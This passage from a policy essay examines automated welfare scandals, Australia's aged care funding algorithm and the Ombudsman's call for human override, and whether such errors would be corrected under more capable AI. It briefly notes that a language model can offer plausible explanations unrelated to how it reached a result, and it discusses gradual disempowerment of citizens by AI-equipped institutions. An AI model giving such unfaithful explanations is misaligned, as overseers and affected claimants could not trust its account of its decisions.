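Michigan's victims also waited years for compensation. The state announced US$20.8 million in refunds in 2017, two years after it switched off automatic fraud findings. Grant Bauserman and other claimants also wanted damages, and they spent seven years arguing over whether they could sue the state for them. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that they could, because they alleged that the state had taken their property without a fair procedure. The state settled for US$20 million later that year. In the separate federal case, the judges protected the two remaining supervisors from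 liability, so the public paid for the mistakes instead of the people who ran the system.

The Dutch government tried to be quicker and more generous. It promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, without requiring proof of losses. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 officials had accepted about 40,000. The flat sum was generous for a parent who had repaid €2,000 but far too little for one who had lost her house. Parents with larger losses could claim more, but they had to document those losses, and many were still waiting for a decision years after the cabinet resigned. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, a payment from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation.

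On money, all three schemes fail the strict version of the persistence test. The governments accepted that they had been wrong, and courts or politicians made them pay. But correction took so long that many people waited longer for compensation than the scheme had lasted. Correction can also be slow when the scheme isn't automated. Austaxpolicy's *Ombudsman releases second investigation report* describes how Centrelink unlawfully assigned people's earnings to the wrong fortnights from about 2003, more than a decade before Robodebt, until December 2020. In March 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* reported that four agencies had been unfair in how they compensated people for official errors. The problems it lists include inflexible readings of the law and a failure to put large-scale errors right before people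 complained.

### What became of the recommendations

The royal commission made 57 recommendations, many about the ordinary treatment of claimants. One, included in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), would stop the markers that identify vulnerable people from expiring automatically. Others dealt with how officials prepare budget proposals and answer the Ombudsman, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has implemented these.

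There has been less progress on the two recommendations that dealt most directly with automated decisions. One was for a legal framework under which people could seek review of an automated decision and read a plain explanation of it, and outside experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The other was for a body to monitor and audit such decisions. In October 2026, more than three years later, the Ombudsman found that the health department was following neither in its aged care assessments. He could criticise the department, but a royal commission's recommendation is not binding until parliament makes it law.

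Parliament did pass one much narrower rule in 2024. From December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make by computer. A claimant will be able to find out that a program is involved, but the rule doesn't entitle her to have a person look at the result.

### The home care algorithm

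Since 1 November 2025, a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has decided how much help older Australians can get to keep living at home. It is part of a reform that followed a damning royal commission into aged care. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls it a rules-based algorithm. It doesn't learn from data, and the same answers always lead to the same result.

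An assessor interviews the older person about her health, memory, daily life and need for company, and enters the answers. One algorithm then places her in one of eight funding levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Another rates how urgently she needs support, which determines how long she will wait. The assessor still helps draw up the support plan and can approve some services, but only within the limits the algorithms set. An assessor who thinks the funding level is wrong can't change it.

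Substitution is more complete here than it was in Robodebt. Centrelink's officers could at least reduce a debt if someone managed to reach them. An aged care assessor has no authority to act on what she saw, even though she has met the person, often in that person's home.

The government's reason is consistency. In the Senate debate recorded in OpenAustralia's *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill* (2026), Senator Nita Green said that people with very similar needs used to get very different packages, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved 20 to 25 per cent of packages nationally at level 4, then the highest level, but as many as 60 per cent in some places. She also said that A$4 billion in care funding had built up unspent in people's accounts while others waited.

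Penny Allman-Payne, a Greens senator, replied that a higher share of large packages in one place doesn't prove unfairness, because the people there may be sicker. She is right, though a gap between 25 and 60 per cent is a lot for sickness to explain. The government could have settled the matter by having several assessors independently assess the same people, since wide disagreement would have shown that discretion was the problem.

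Even then, consistency wouldn't show that the new results were right. A tool that placed every person with dementia one level too low would be consistent. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* explains that the best way to build such a tool is to assess a large number of people, record the care they actually need, and check whether that care works. No public evidence shows that the department did this. Experts instead estimated how much support each set of answers called for.

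The tool also combines eleven separate tests, each with its own error rate. Suppose that each test is right 95 per cent of the time and that their errors are independent. The chance that all eleven are right is:

0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57

So 43 per cent of people would have an error somewhere in their assessment. The 95 per cent is a made-up figure, and many of these errors would be too small to change anyone's level. But a wrong level costs between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, and the person best placed to notice the error can't correct the result.

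### Complaints and a quarrel about cost

About 800 people had asked for a review by the time the Ombudsman was investigating. That is a small number for a national system, but Michigan's unappealed fraud findings are a reason not to treat it as a measure of accuracy. People often don't know how the tool arrived at their level, so they have little basis for a challenge. Allman-Payne described a couple who were too frightened of the algorithm to be assessed, so they will not appear in any count of appeals. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* reports a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

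Care providers complained too. Their representative body, Ageing Australia, said it had more than 150 examples of wrong results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn more when their clients have more funding, so their examples deserve some caution. Lynda Henderson, who had no such interest, helped to design the tool and said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into something that dictates the answer.

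On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to let assessors override the algorithm's result. The Coalition, the Greens and the independent David Pocock proposed the bill, and only Labor voted against it. It would also have required decision notices to explain how the algorithm and the assessor's judgement had each affected the outcome, and given everyone assessed since November 2025 the right to a new assessment.

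Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said the bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lengthen waits by about five months. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) calls these claims unsubstantiated. Allman-Payne took the cost estimate as an unintended admission that assessors would often award more than the tool does, because an override could not otherwise cost that much.

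The minister's figure is certainly hard to reconcile with his other claim, that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". Suppose the lower estimate covers four years and each override moves someone up by A$20,000 a year, the largest gap between neighbouring levels. Then the number of people with increased funding at any time would be:

A$6 billion ÷ (4 × A$20,000) = 75,000

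That is more than one in six of the 420,000 people the government expects in the program by mid-2027. If the increases were smaller, the number would be larger. Rae could answer that assessors would override the tool even when it was right, out of kindness or because families pressed them. In that case the saving comes from stopping assessors from being generous, and the argument resembles the Michigan contractor's complaint that staff were reluctant to find fraud. Nobody can tell from the cost alone whether the assessors or the tool would be wrong.

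Ministers have to ration the money. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, and money that a lenient assessor gives to one person isn't available to the next in the queue. This is a better argument for automation than any that Robodebt's ministers had, but it supports a budget for overrides, or a second opinion on expensive ones, at least as well as it supports banning overrides.

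### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, reported on 26 October 2026, almost a year after the tool came into use. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and said that "a reasonable person would, in my view, lack confidence" in its fairness and consistency. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his view that officials had not understood important parts of the law they had drafted, and perhaps still didn't.

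The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it had used to adjust the classification algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and an earlier law. Anne Ruston, the opposition senator who introduced the override bill, had told the Senate in July that officials had admitted that the algorithm was not part of the live trial, that they had tested it only inside the department, and that they had removed the override for budget reasons.

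UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that Anderson also found the department had not checked whether all the assessors held the required clinical qualifications. The algorithm depends on what assessors type in, so one who misses the signs of dementia will produce a low score. A better-qualified colleague who spots the mistake can only send the form back for correction. This weakens the argument that the unchecked qualifications could justify limiting assessors' discretion.

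His investigation did not test the tool's clinical accuracy or establish how often it gets people's needs wrong. Critics who say that it systematically underestimates need may be right, but they can't cite his report as evidence. He argues that nobody outside the department could check the tool's accuracy. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before his report, and it was still unclear whether experts could use this information to reproduce a result.

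The most important of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's ten recommendations is a change in the law. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he wants the officials who sign off assessments to be able to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. His other recommendations include an independent review of the system, clearer explanations of how to appeal, and stronger audits.

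The department only "noted" the recommendation on overrides. It prefers an escalation route for exceptional circumstances, which the government expects to open in January 2027. The official who signs off an assessment will be able to refer a difficult case to the System Governor, the head of the health department, who will be able to change the result. But the System Governor is also responsible for the program's budget, and the route will help an older person only if an official first decides that her case is unusual. Someone whose needs the tool underestimates in an ordinary way may never qualify. Anderson doubted that the route would be enough.

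The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, due in the first half of 2027. On 18 August the Senate agreed to a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool. The Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026) reproduces the motion in full. According to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a Senate committee made 19 recommendations about home care in November, including an immediate change in the law to allow overrides. Neither the motion nor the recommendations bind the government, and the bill needs to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

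### Jobseekers and disability plans

Two other Australian schemes help show whether the lessons of Robodebt lasted. One is the jobseeker penalty system. Parliament gave officials discretion in 2022, but the system's software left it out. Brookes reports in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that the government wrongly cancelled payments to more than 1,000 people as a result. The Ombudsman called this "contrary to the law" and possibly "catastrophic" for vulnerable people.

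This safeguard was law from 2022 and didn't decay, but for more than two years it had no effect on the people it was meant to protect. Penalties resumed in August 2026. The government justifies them by arguing that people who receive unemployment payments should have to look for work or prepare for it, which most voters probably accept. That argument doesn't depend on a computer imposing the penalty, and it was compatible with the discretion parliament added in 2022.

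The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The Medical Republic's *Computers still decide who gets care* describes the scheme's move towards software that generates a person's budget after a needs assessment, which critics call "robo-planning". A bill that UTS had criticised for enabling automated decisions passed the Senate in August 2026 with the Coalition's support. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reports that the wider reforms are forecast to save A$37.8 billion over four years.

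The government says the changes will make the scheme safer, clearer and more sustainable. Butler adds in *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate* that they clarify who is eligible and include safeguards for people who need continuous care. The concern about cost is legitimate, because a scheme that runs out of public support would help nobody, and most of the forecast savings may be unrelated to software. But Robodebt's design also included a large savings target and a program that sets people's budgets. It is also odd that the Senate supported human override for older people in July and passed this bill a month later.

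### Would European law have done better?

The EU has adopted stronger rules. Its AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, a power that Australian assessors lack. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

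A law like the EU's AI Act might not have covered the Australian schemes, because the Act is not meant for software that only carries out rules written by people. Averaging an income is such a rule, and a funding algorithm built from fixed rules probably falls outside the Act too. The Dutch risk model would be much easier to bring under it because it used machine learning. A law aimed at sophisticated AI can therefore miss the crude programs that have done most of the damage in welfare so far. Article 22 of the EU's older privacy law is more useful here because it limits fully automated decisions of any kind.

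Britain inherited that article and loosened it in 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act gives organisations more freedom to make important decisions without human involvement, provided that they tell the person and let her put her case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive information, such as health data. So a British version of the aged care tool would face tighter limits than a British Robodebt, since earnings don't count as sensitive. Both would have to offer human intervention on request. Ms H could have used such a right, but it wouldn't have helped people who never saw their letters.

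### Caught sooner, or just repeated?

One reading of this record is that safeguards weaken because the reasons to automate remain. Automation still offers savings and uniform decisions after a scandal, while public anger fades. Australia removed assessors' discretion over home care little more than two years after the royal commission reported, under a Labor government that had campaigned on Robodebt. The Coalition, which had introduced Robodebt, sponsored the bill to restore human judgement once it was in opposition. Both parties have been keener on human judgement in opposition, which supports the idea that the pressure to automate comes more from being in government than from any one party's attitude to people on benefits.

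The dates give only limited support to the other reading, that each failure now comes to light faster. The Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in 2017, about six months after the department released its first cases into the automated system. The Ombudsman announced the investigation of the aged care tool in April 2026, between five and six months after it came into use. The office took three months to report on Robodebt and about six to report on the aged care tool.

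The quality of the scrutiny has improved, however. In 2017 officials misled the Ombudsman, who recommended improvements to an unlawful scheme. In 2026 his successor told the government to change the law, and the Senate and much of the press were on his side. The stakes were also different, because the aged care tool hasn't sent anyone a false debt. The government conceded an escalation route within eight months of starting to use the tool, while Robodebt's ministers took more than three years to concede anything as important.

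However, the concession had not fixed the problem by November 2026, when the tool was still setting people's funding and assessors still couldn't overrule it. A court challenge like the one that ended Robodebt may not work either. Amato won because averaging had no basis in the statute, whereas the rules behind the aged care tool went through parliament. Anderson's remarks about the department's grasp of its own legal framework suggest that a challenge isn't hopeless, but a court can't strike down valid rules just because they are bad policy.

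Robodebt's victims could get their money back, but a woman of 88 who goes a year without enough help to wash and dress can't be given that year's care later. According to HeadTopics, more than 6,400 people died while waiting for home care funding. The queue is mostly due to a shortage of packages rather than a faulty algorithm, but the algorithm determines each person's place in it.

The decay reading therefore explains why these schemes keep appearing, while the faster-correction reading explains, at best, why the latest one has drawn a better response. The independent review due in the first half of 2027 should help to decide between them. If it recommends an override and the government legislates for one, Australia will have taken less than two years to correct a scheme that was lawful and popular with the treasury, and will have done so without court action. If the government keeps only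 the exceptional route, it will have rejected the right advice from its Ombudsman, its Senate and its own reviewers.

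## Would the same corrections work if the administration ran on more capable AI?

The software behind all three scandals was crude. It did a lot of damage, but its mistakes were simple enough for a journalist or a barrister to understand quickly.

Correcting these errors depended on outsiders who could demonstrate them by hand, officials who objected or later testified, and written records of what people had decided. It also depended on judges independent of the department, and on voters and professionals whose cooperation the state needed. More capable AI could weaken all of these conditions, but it could also strengthen most of them. The clearest evidence from 2025 and 2026 is that claimants have started using chatbots to write their appeals.

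### Payslips against a well-written letter

The woman in the earlier example worked for half the year, spent the other half on benefit, and got a false debt of A$2,925 because the department averaged her income over the whole year. She can refute it with 13 payslips and proof of the date she left her job. Anyone who compares these with the A$600 the department assumed she earned every fortnight will see the mistake, without knowing anything about computers.

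Now suppose that a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, handles her case. It processes her whole file and her bank statements and produces two pages of clear prose. According to this letter, her job officially ended in December, but the owner of the business paid her A$900 in each of four later fortnights, and in February she told the call centre that she was helping out at the shop. The letter concludes that she went on working off the books. Under the same simplified benefit rules, she owes:

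4 × 0.50 × (A$900 − A$150) = A$1,500

The payments and the phone call are real, but the owner is her sister, who was repaying a loan, and the help was one unpaid afternoon. Payslips can't settle the question, because someone working off the books wouldn't have any. She now has to prove that the payments were for a loan and that she wasn't paid for work.

A suspicious caseworker could make the same mistake. The bigger problem is that the next claimant's letter would contain a different mistake. Income averaging repeated one mistake in hundreds of thousands of cases, so the prospect of losing to Deanna Amato in court threatened the whole scheme. A lawyer who gets the A$1,500 debt cancelled shows only that the system misread one set of bank statements. To show that it misreads them too often, someone would have to recheck a large sample of files, which the agency holds.

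Some evidence suggests that a model can convey the general content of a case file and still miss the page that matters. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models helped to trace themes through a family's case, but they couldn't correctly identify which notes contained information about the agency's goals for the family, especially in complex cases. This may not hold for records such as bank statements, or for newer models. More accurate models would help claimants as a group, but reviewers who see mostly sound letters are less likely to question a faulty one.

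Better AI could also have prevented some of the harm. A program that could read Ms H's file might well have found her employer's letter before Centrelink first wrote to her. Auditors can also test a program in ways they can't test a clerk, but only if the agency gives them access. They can run it on a thousand invented files in which they know what everyone earned, or change an applicant's nationality and see whether the result changes.

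### When the claimant has an assistant too

In the opposite case, the woman uploads the letter and her bank statements to her own AI assistant. It flags that the four payments came from her sister's personal account, not from the business, and that the first has "loan" in the reference line. It finds the original transfer to her sister in the previous year's statements. Then it drafts half a page asking the agency to cancel the debt, with both transfers attached, and she sends it before the deadline.

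An assistant like this would have been even more useful against Robodebt. It could have warned Mr S, the security guard, that confirming his annual income meant agreeing to have it averaged, and it could have worked out Ms D's fortnightly earnings from her payslips and diary. It wouldn't have helped people who never saw their letters, unless they had already given it access to their government accounts.

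A real American housing case offers a parallel. Marcus's *The new public defender* describes Lynn White, a Californian who fell behind on payments for her mobile home and lost her case with a court-appointed lawyer. She appealed without a lawyer, using ChatGPT and Perplexity to examine the judge's decisions and draft her responses. She overturned the eviction notice and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent. Reporters look for success stories, so her case is weak evidence of how the average litigant would do.

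AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could go further. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, a columnist asked one whether the council tax on a house was fair. It replied that the house was in a higher tax band than all its neighbours and suggested next steps. The columnist stopped it there, but the article predicts that the agent would have gathered the evidence and filed the appeal for about 12p.

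Most people still use AI in simpler ways. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases in which officials or reputable outsiders linked a surge in claims, complaints or other submissions to AI. In 87 per cent of them, people used language models to write legally sophisticated text cheaply, and nearly always handled the rest of the process themselves.

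### What happened in Germany's social courts

Claimants can challenge benefit decisions in Germany's social courts at little financial risk. They usually pay no court fees, don't need a lawyer, and don't have to pay the agency's costs if they lose. The judge must also investigate the facts, so a badly argued claim can still succeed.

According to *Deutlich mehr Verfahren bei Sozialgerichten*, a dpa news agency report, ordinary claims rose by 10 per cent in 2025, but urgent applications rose by 47 per cent, from 26,995 to almost 40,000. *Sozialgerichte warnen vor KI-Klagen* (2026) reports that urgent applications in Lower Saxony rose from 1,495 to 3,083.

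Nobody knows how much of this is due to AI. The German judges' association attributed the rise to more disputes over basic income support and social insurance. Marcus Howe, a judge and court spokesman in Berlin, thinks AI is certainly part of the explanation, but he also points to tougher benefit sanctions (Último Segundo, *Processos gerados por IA inundam tribunais na Alemanha*, 2026). Schmitz himself told the dpa agency that causation is extremely hard to establish (Berliner Abendblatt, *Antragsflut*).

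American federal courts show a similar pattern, with the same uncertainty. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33 per cent to 16.94 per cent after AI tools became widely available. In the two categories of case it examined more closely, 13.9 per cent of the complaints that people wrote without a standard form showed signs of AI drafting, after subtracting the share that the same test would flag in older complaints.

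Christine Fuchsloch, president of Germany's Federal Social Court, says in taz's *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* that some claimants who use AI win extra benefits or avert a cut, but clearly not the majority. She worries about the others, who blame the court rather than the chatbot and then use the chatbot to draft another filing. Julia Pfeffer, a social court judge in Hesse, says in WNOZ's *KI erleichtert Rechtsweg und erhöht Zahl der Sozialklagen* that AI often seems to recommend urgent applications that have little chance of success.

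Many people can benefit even when the success rate is low. If only one in ten of the roughly 13,000 extra urgent applications succeeded, about 1,300 people would have got money they needed quickly. Many of them would otherwise have had no help. Fuchsloch mentions a claimant who approached 25 lawyers without finding one to take the case, and says the number of social law specialists keeps falling, partly because the work pays badly.

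Michigan's experience shows why a surge in appeals shouldn't be treated as a nuisance. The state's agency later reversed most of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. If everyone who stayed silent had used a chatbot to appeal, Michigan's judges would have complained about the paperwork too, but most of the appeals would have been justified.

### Can the judges keep up?

German judges must deal with urgent applications first, so ordinary cases wait longer. The filings are also growing. The president of the social court in Potsdam received an 800-page complaint, and *Bürgergeld-Klagewelle durch KI* mentions an application of 4,500 pages. Howe says AI-written claims are so impersonal that he has trouble working out what the real problem is.

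A long claim can hurt the claimant as well. IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise* describes a health service employee who used the chatbot Grok to write a 282-page claim with 67 allegations. The employee told the judge that only about a tenth of them mattered, but couldn't say which. This was an employment case, but a benefit claimant could easily do the same.

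Governments can respond by making it harder to complain. In November 2026 Germany's justice ministers agreed to set up a working group on the problem, and Hesse's minister suggested charging €15 for urgent applications, a small sum for most people but a large one for someone whose benefit has just stopped. Fuchsloch objects that fees would also deter people with good claims. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had added obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases they studied. Such measures work quickly, but they tend to deter the people who most need help.

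Gentler options include page limits like those at the European Court of Human Rights, which Holger Lange of the German welfare association VdK proposes, according to Bindra's *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe*. Fuchsloch would rather tell people that every social court has an office where staff will write down a claim in a sensible form for free.

Courts could also use AI. Último Segundo reports that German courts can't use it to summarise these filings, for security and data protection reasons. Baden-Württemberg is developing an assistant to summarise them and plans to test it in selected social courts in 2027. Judges in Hesse already use AI to search legal databases, but Pfeffer says they still have to read the files. Fuchsloch's court is examining tools that check whether the judgments a claimant cites exist.

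Summaries worry me more than searches, because a summary of the letter about the woman's sister could be accurate and still leave out the loan. The problem would be worse if the court and the agency used the same underlying model. Suppose the agency's system misreads 5 files in 100, and the court's tool misses one misreading in five. If the two tools make unrelated mistakes, 1 case in 100 gets past both, but if they make the same mistakes, all 5 could.

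A hearing would probably expose that mistake quickly, because a judge would ask who owned the shop. Fuchsloch wants oral hearings to remain central because they let judges ask questions and explain the law. She also says Germany's constitution entrusts judging to human judges, so an AI court would be unconstitutional.

Even a court that keeps up with individual cases may not settle the legal questions they raise, because more claims in the lower courts don't automatically lead to more rulings from the highest one. Appeals on points of law can change how an agency treats everyone, as the Australian litigation did. The Federal Social Court received only 152 such appeals in 2025, down from 208 a year earlier. Fuchsloch thinks restrictive rules on admitting them may be one reason for the fall, and nothing suggests that AI caused it.

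### The staff and the paperwork

Centrelink's compliance officers learned that debts were wrong from people who rang to explain. If software answers the phone, fewer officials will hear those explanations, and fewer will be able to tell a journalist or testify to an inquiry. An agency could program its system to alert an outside auditor whenever it raises a series of debts without any evidence of earnings, but Robodebt's officials worked around their own lawyers' advice, so they would be unlikely to have chosen such a safeguard.

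So far, the AI tools in American benefit offices mostly assist staff. According to MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*, frontline employees at the Social Security Administration use a chatbot every day to search the agency's policy documents and find links to the relevant passages. Staff have also used it to argue with designers about what should appear on screen. That could help an official who suspects that an instruction is wrong. But because the chatbot searches the agency's own documents, a Centrelink officer who asked a similar tool about averaging in 2016 might have quickly received a well-referenced answer that repeated the department's mistake.

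Nava Labs, which develops public-benefits software, has piloted tools for caseworkers in several states. ExecutiveBiz's *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers* reports that Nava's chatbot improved the accuracy of caseworkers' decisions by about 40 per cent in an evaluation with 125 caseworkers. This figure seems to come from the developer. Less experienced staff gained more, which is good for claimants now but could make it easier for an agency to let go of its experienced staff, who are the most likely to remember that the rules used to be different.

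Brian Peltier, the chief AI officer at Social Security, says that moving willing customers online would free staff to help people who need it in person. That depends on who decides how to use the time saved. A finance ministry may prefer to cut staff jobs, as Robodebt's planners intended.

British councils have gone further in using AI for paperwork than for decisions. Some already use it to summarise information and draft documents, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’*. The table separates tools already in use from pilots and plans.

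| Tool | Stage | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy chatbot at the US Social Security Administration | In daily use | Finds and links to policy | MeriTalk |
| Drafting tools in some UK councils | In use | Summarise information and draft documents | TechRadar |
| AI search for judges in Hesse | In use | Searches judgments, statutes and commentary | WNOZ |
| Nava Labs' caseworker tools in US states | Pilots | Answer policy questions, process documents and fill in forms | ExecutiveBiz |
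| Assistant for judges in Baden-Württemberg | In development, with court tests planned for 2027 | Structures and summarises filings | Bindra |
| AI agents at the US Social Security Administration | Official says they are ready for use | No specific task announced | MeriTalk |

None of these tools decides a benefit claim. The systems that have done most to determine people's entitlements or debts, including Australia's aged care tool, still run on rules that people wrote.

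AI could make the written record much better or nearly worthless. Robodebt's planners left a written record because they had to persuade ministers, lawyers and one another. Someone who changes how an AI system treats claimants may leave only an edited instruction. The system's explanations can't replace that record, because a language model can give a plausible reason for a result even if that reason played no part in producing it.

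On the other hand, an agency can keep every input and output and the exact version of the model, then rerun a disputed case, which it couldn't do with a human clerk. AI could also search an archive like the royal commission's much faster than people can. But this helps only if the agency keeps the records and outsiders can get them.

Access to government information is already under some pressure. Schmitz and colleagues report that Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Britain's information regulator is more generous and still counts AI-drafted requests as requests, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), although authorities can refuse some repeated or coordinated ones.

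### Voters and professionals

AI could make it easier for claimants to turn a grievance into a law. David Altman, a political scientist, argues that one motivated person can now draft a legally sound citizens' initiative that would once have needed a team of lawyers. But in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), he expects the organisations that refine such demands, such as unions and community groups, to lose influence, because they rely on meetings and trust while a rich interest group can generate thousands of fake supporters. His main example is an invented referendum in 2029, so his argument rests on incentives rather than measured effects.

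Robodebt's victims had trouble finding one another. An AI assistant would help if it could tell users that thousands of others had received the same letter, but someone would first have to pool the cases.

Private assistants could also make a scandal less likely by solving problems quietly. If anyone with a good assistant could get a false debt cancelled within a week, the department could keep charging people without one. Many of the people best able to complain to a newspaper would no longer have a false debt to complain about.

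Professionals matter here because they can look beyond one client. Victoria Legal Aid kept challenging averaging after the department recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt. An AI assistant designed to serve only Masterton might reasonably have advised her to accept the better result and drop the case.

### Would a personal AI for everyone be enough?

One proposed answer to gradual disempowerment is to give each person an AI representative that acts only in that person's interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends developing such representatives, but one of its co-authors argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that they won't be enough.

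States and companies will have AI representatives too, and will be able to spend far more on computing power. Today, a company that wants to outwit you has to rely on its employees, the cleverest of whom may be no cleverer than you are, but AI removes that limit. Even if every representative were equally capable, a company could make all of its representatives share information and pursue the same goal, while everybody else's would be working for people who want different things. The essay concludes that people would still need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

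The co-author admits that the effect of unequal AI on bargaining is uncertain. Their research group tried to study it by having AI systems negotiate with one another, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money.

One commenter proposed that the government address the inequality by assigning every citizen an equally powerful AI, with the AIs debating under fixed rules in a kind of enormous parliament. The commenter thought this would work only if the government also banned unregulated competition outside it. Another replied that personal AIs could coordinate much better than human negotiators if their users shared values. Such coordination seems quite realistic for people with the same kind of false debt, because they want the same thing and aren't competing for it.

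The second commenter also suggested that people might escape a society that disempowers them by moving to space colonies, or might live well under AI that cared about them, as pets do with humans. Moving to a space colony would not help someone dispute a debt. Pets live in a state of relative disempowerment, so the comparison is more a defense of that outcome than a way to avoid it.

I think the co-author's argument is stronger where people have to bargain than where they only have to be right. A department with a thousand times more computing power still can't change the figures on a payslip. It has a greater advantage when the answer depends on interpreting a huge file, as in the letter about the sister. It also sees every case while each claimant sees only one, so it can give way to the strongest challengers and fight the rest. A public body that pooled anonymised cases and could bring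 test cases would remove much of that advantage, but a legislature would have to create it and keep funding it.

### What a legislature can keep or repeal

AI capability largely determines how easily outsiders can see an error and how many staff an agency needs, and it affects whether courts can handle the volume of appeals. The law determines who has to prove a debt, whether collection stops during an appeal, which records an agency must keep, and whether a claimant gets a human judge without paying a fee.

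Of these, the burden of proof may be the most valuable, because it would work against both crude and highly capable systems. If the agency had to prove that the woman did paid work, and couldn't use its own account of the file as proof, the A$1,500 debt would fail however well the letter was written.

But a legislature can repeal an ordinary law with a simple majority. Germany's guarantee of human judges is safer because changing the constitution takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Governments also sometimes break a law without repealing it, as happened with Robodebt, so claimants needed a way to enforce the law as well.

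If AI helps many more people claim the benefits they are legally entitled to, governments may respond by cutting those benefits. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's welfare ministry bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If everyone entitled to a benefit claimed it, ministers would have to find more money or ask parliament to cut the benefit. An AI assistant can help a claimant find errors in a decision, but it can't overturn a decision that correctly applies a valid law.

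### How far three cases can take us

Three corrections would be weak evidence even if the schemes had been picked at random rather than from those that came to light. If each harmful scheme has the same chance *p* of being corrected, the chance that all three are corrected is *p*³, which is above 5 per cent whenever *p* is above about 0.37. Three out of three is therefore compatible with governments correcting fewer than half of such schemes.

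The bigger difficulty is that the three cases hardly vary in how much AI contributed to the harm. Two used fixed rules, and although the Dutch affair involved machine learning, people did most of the damage. We therefore can't use these cases to extrapolate from simple software to capable AI.

The scandals are better evidence about particular mechanisms. The Australian test cases are a good reason to protect free legal help and independent judges, whatever software an agency buys. But they worked because the same faulty method had produced everyone's debt, and none of the three scandals shows what a court would do about a system that makes a different mistake for each claimant.
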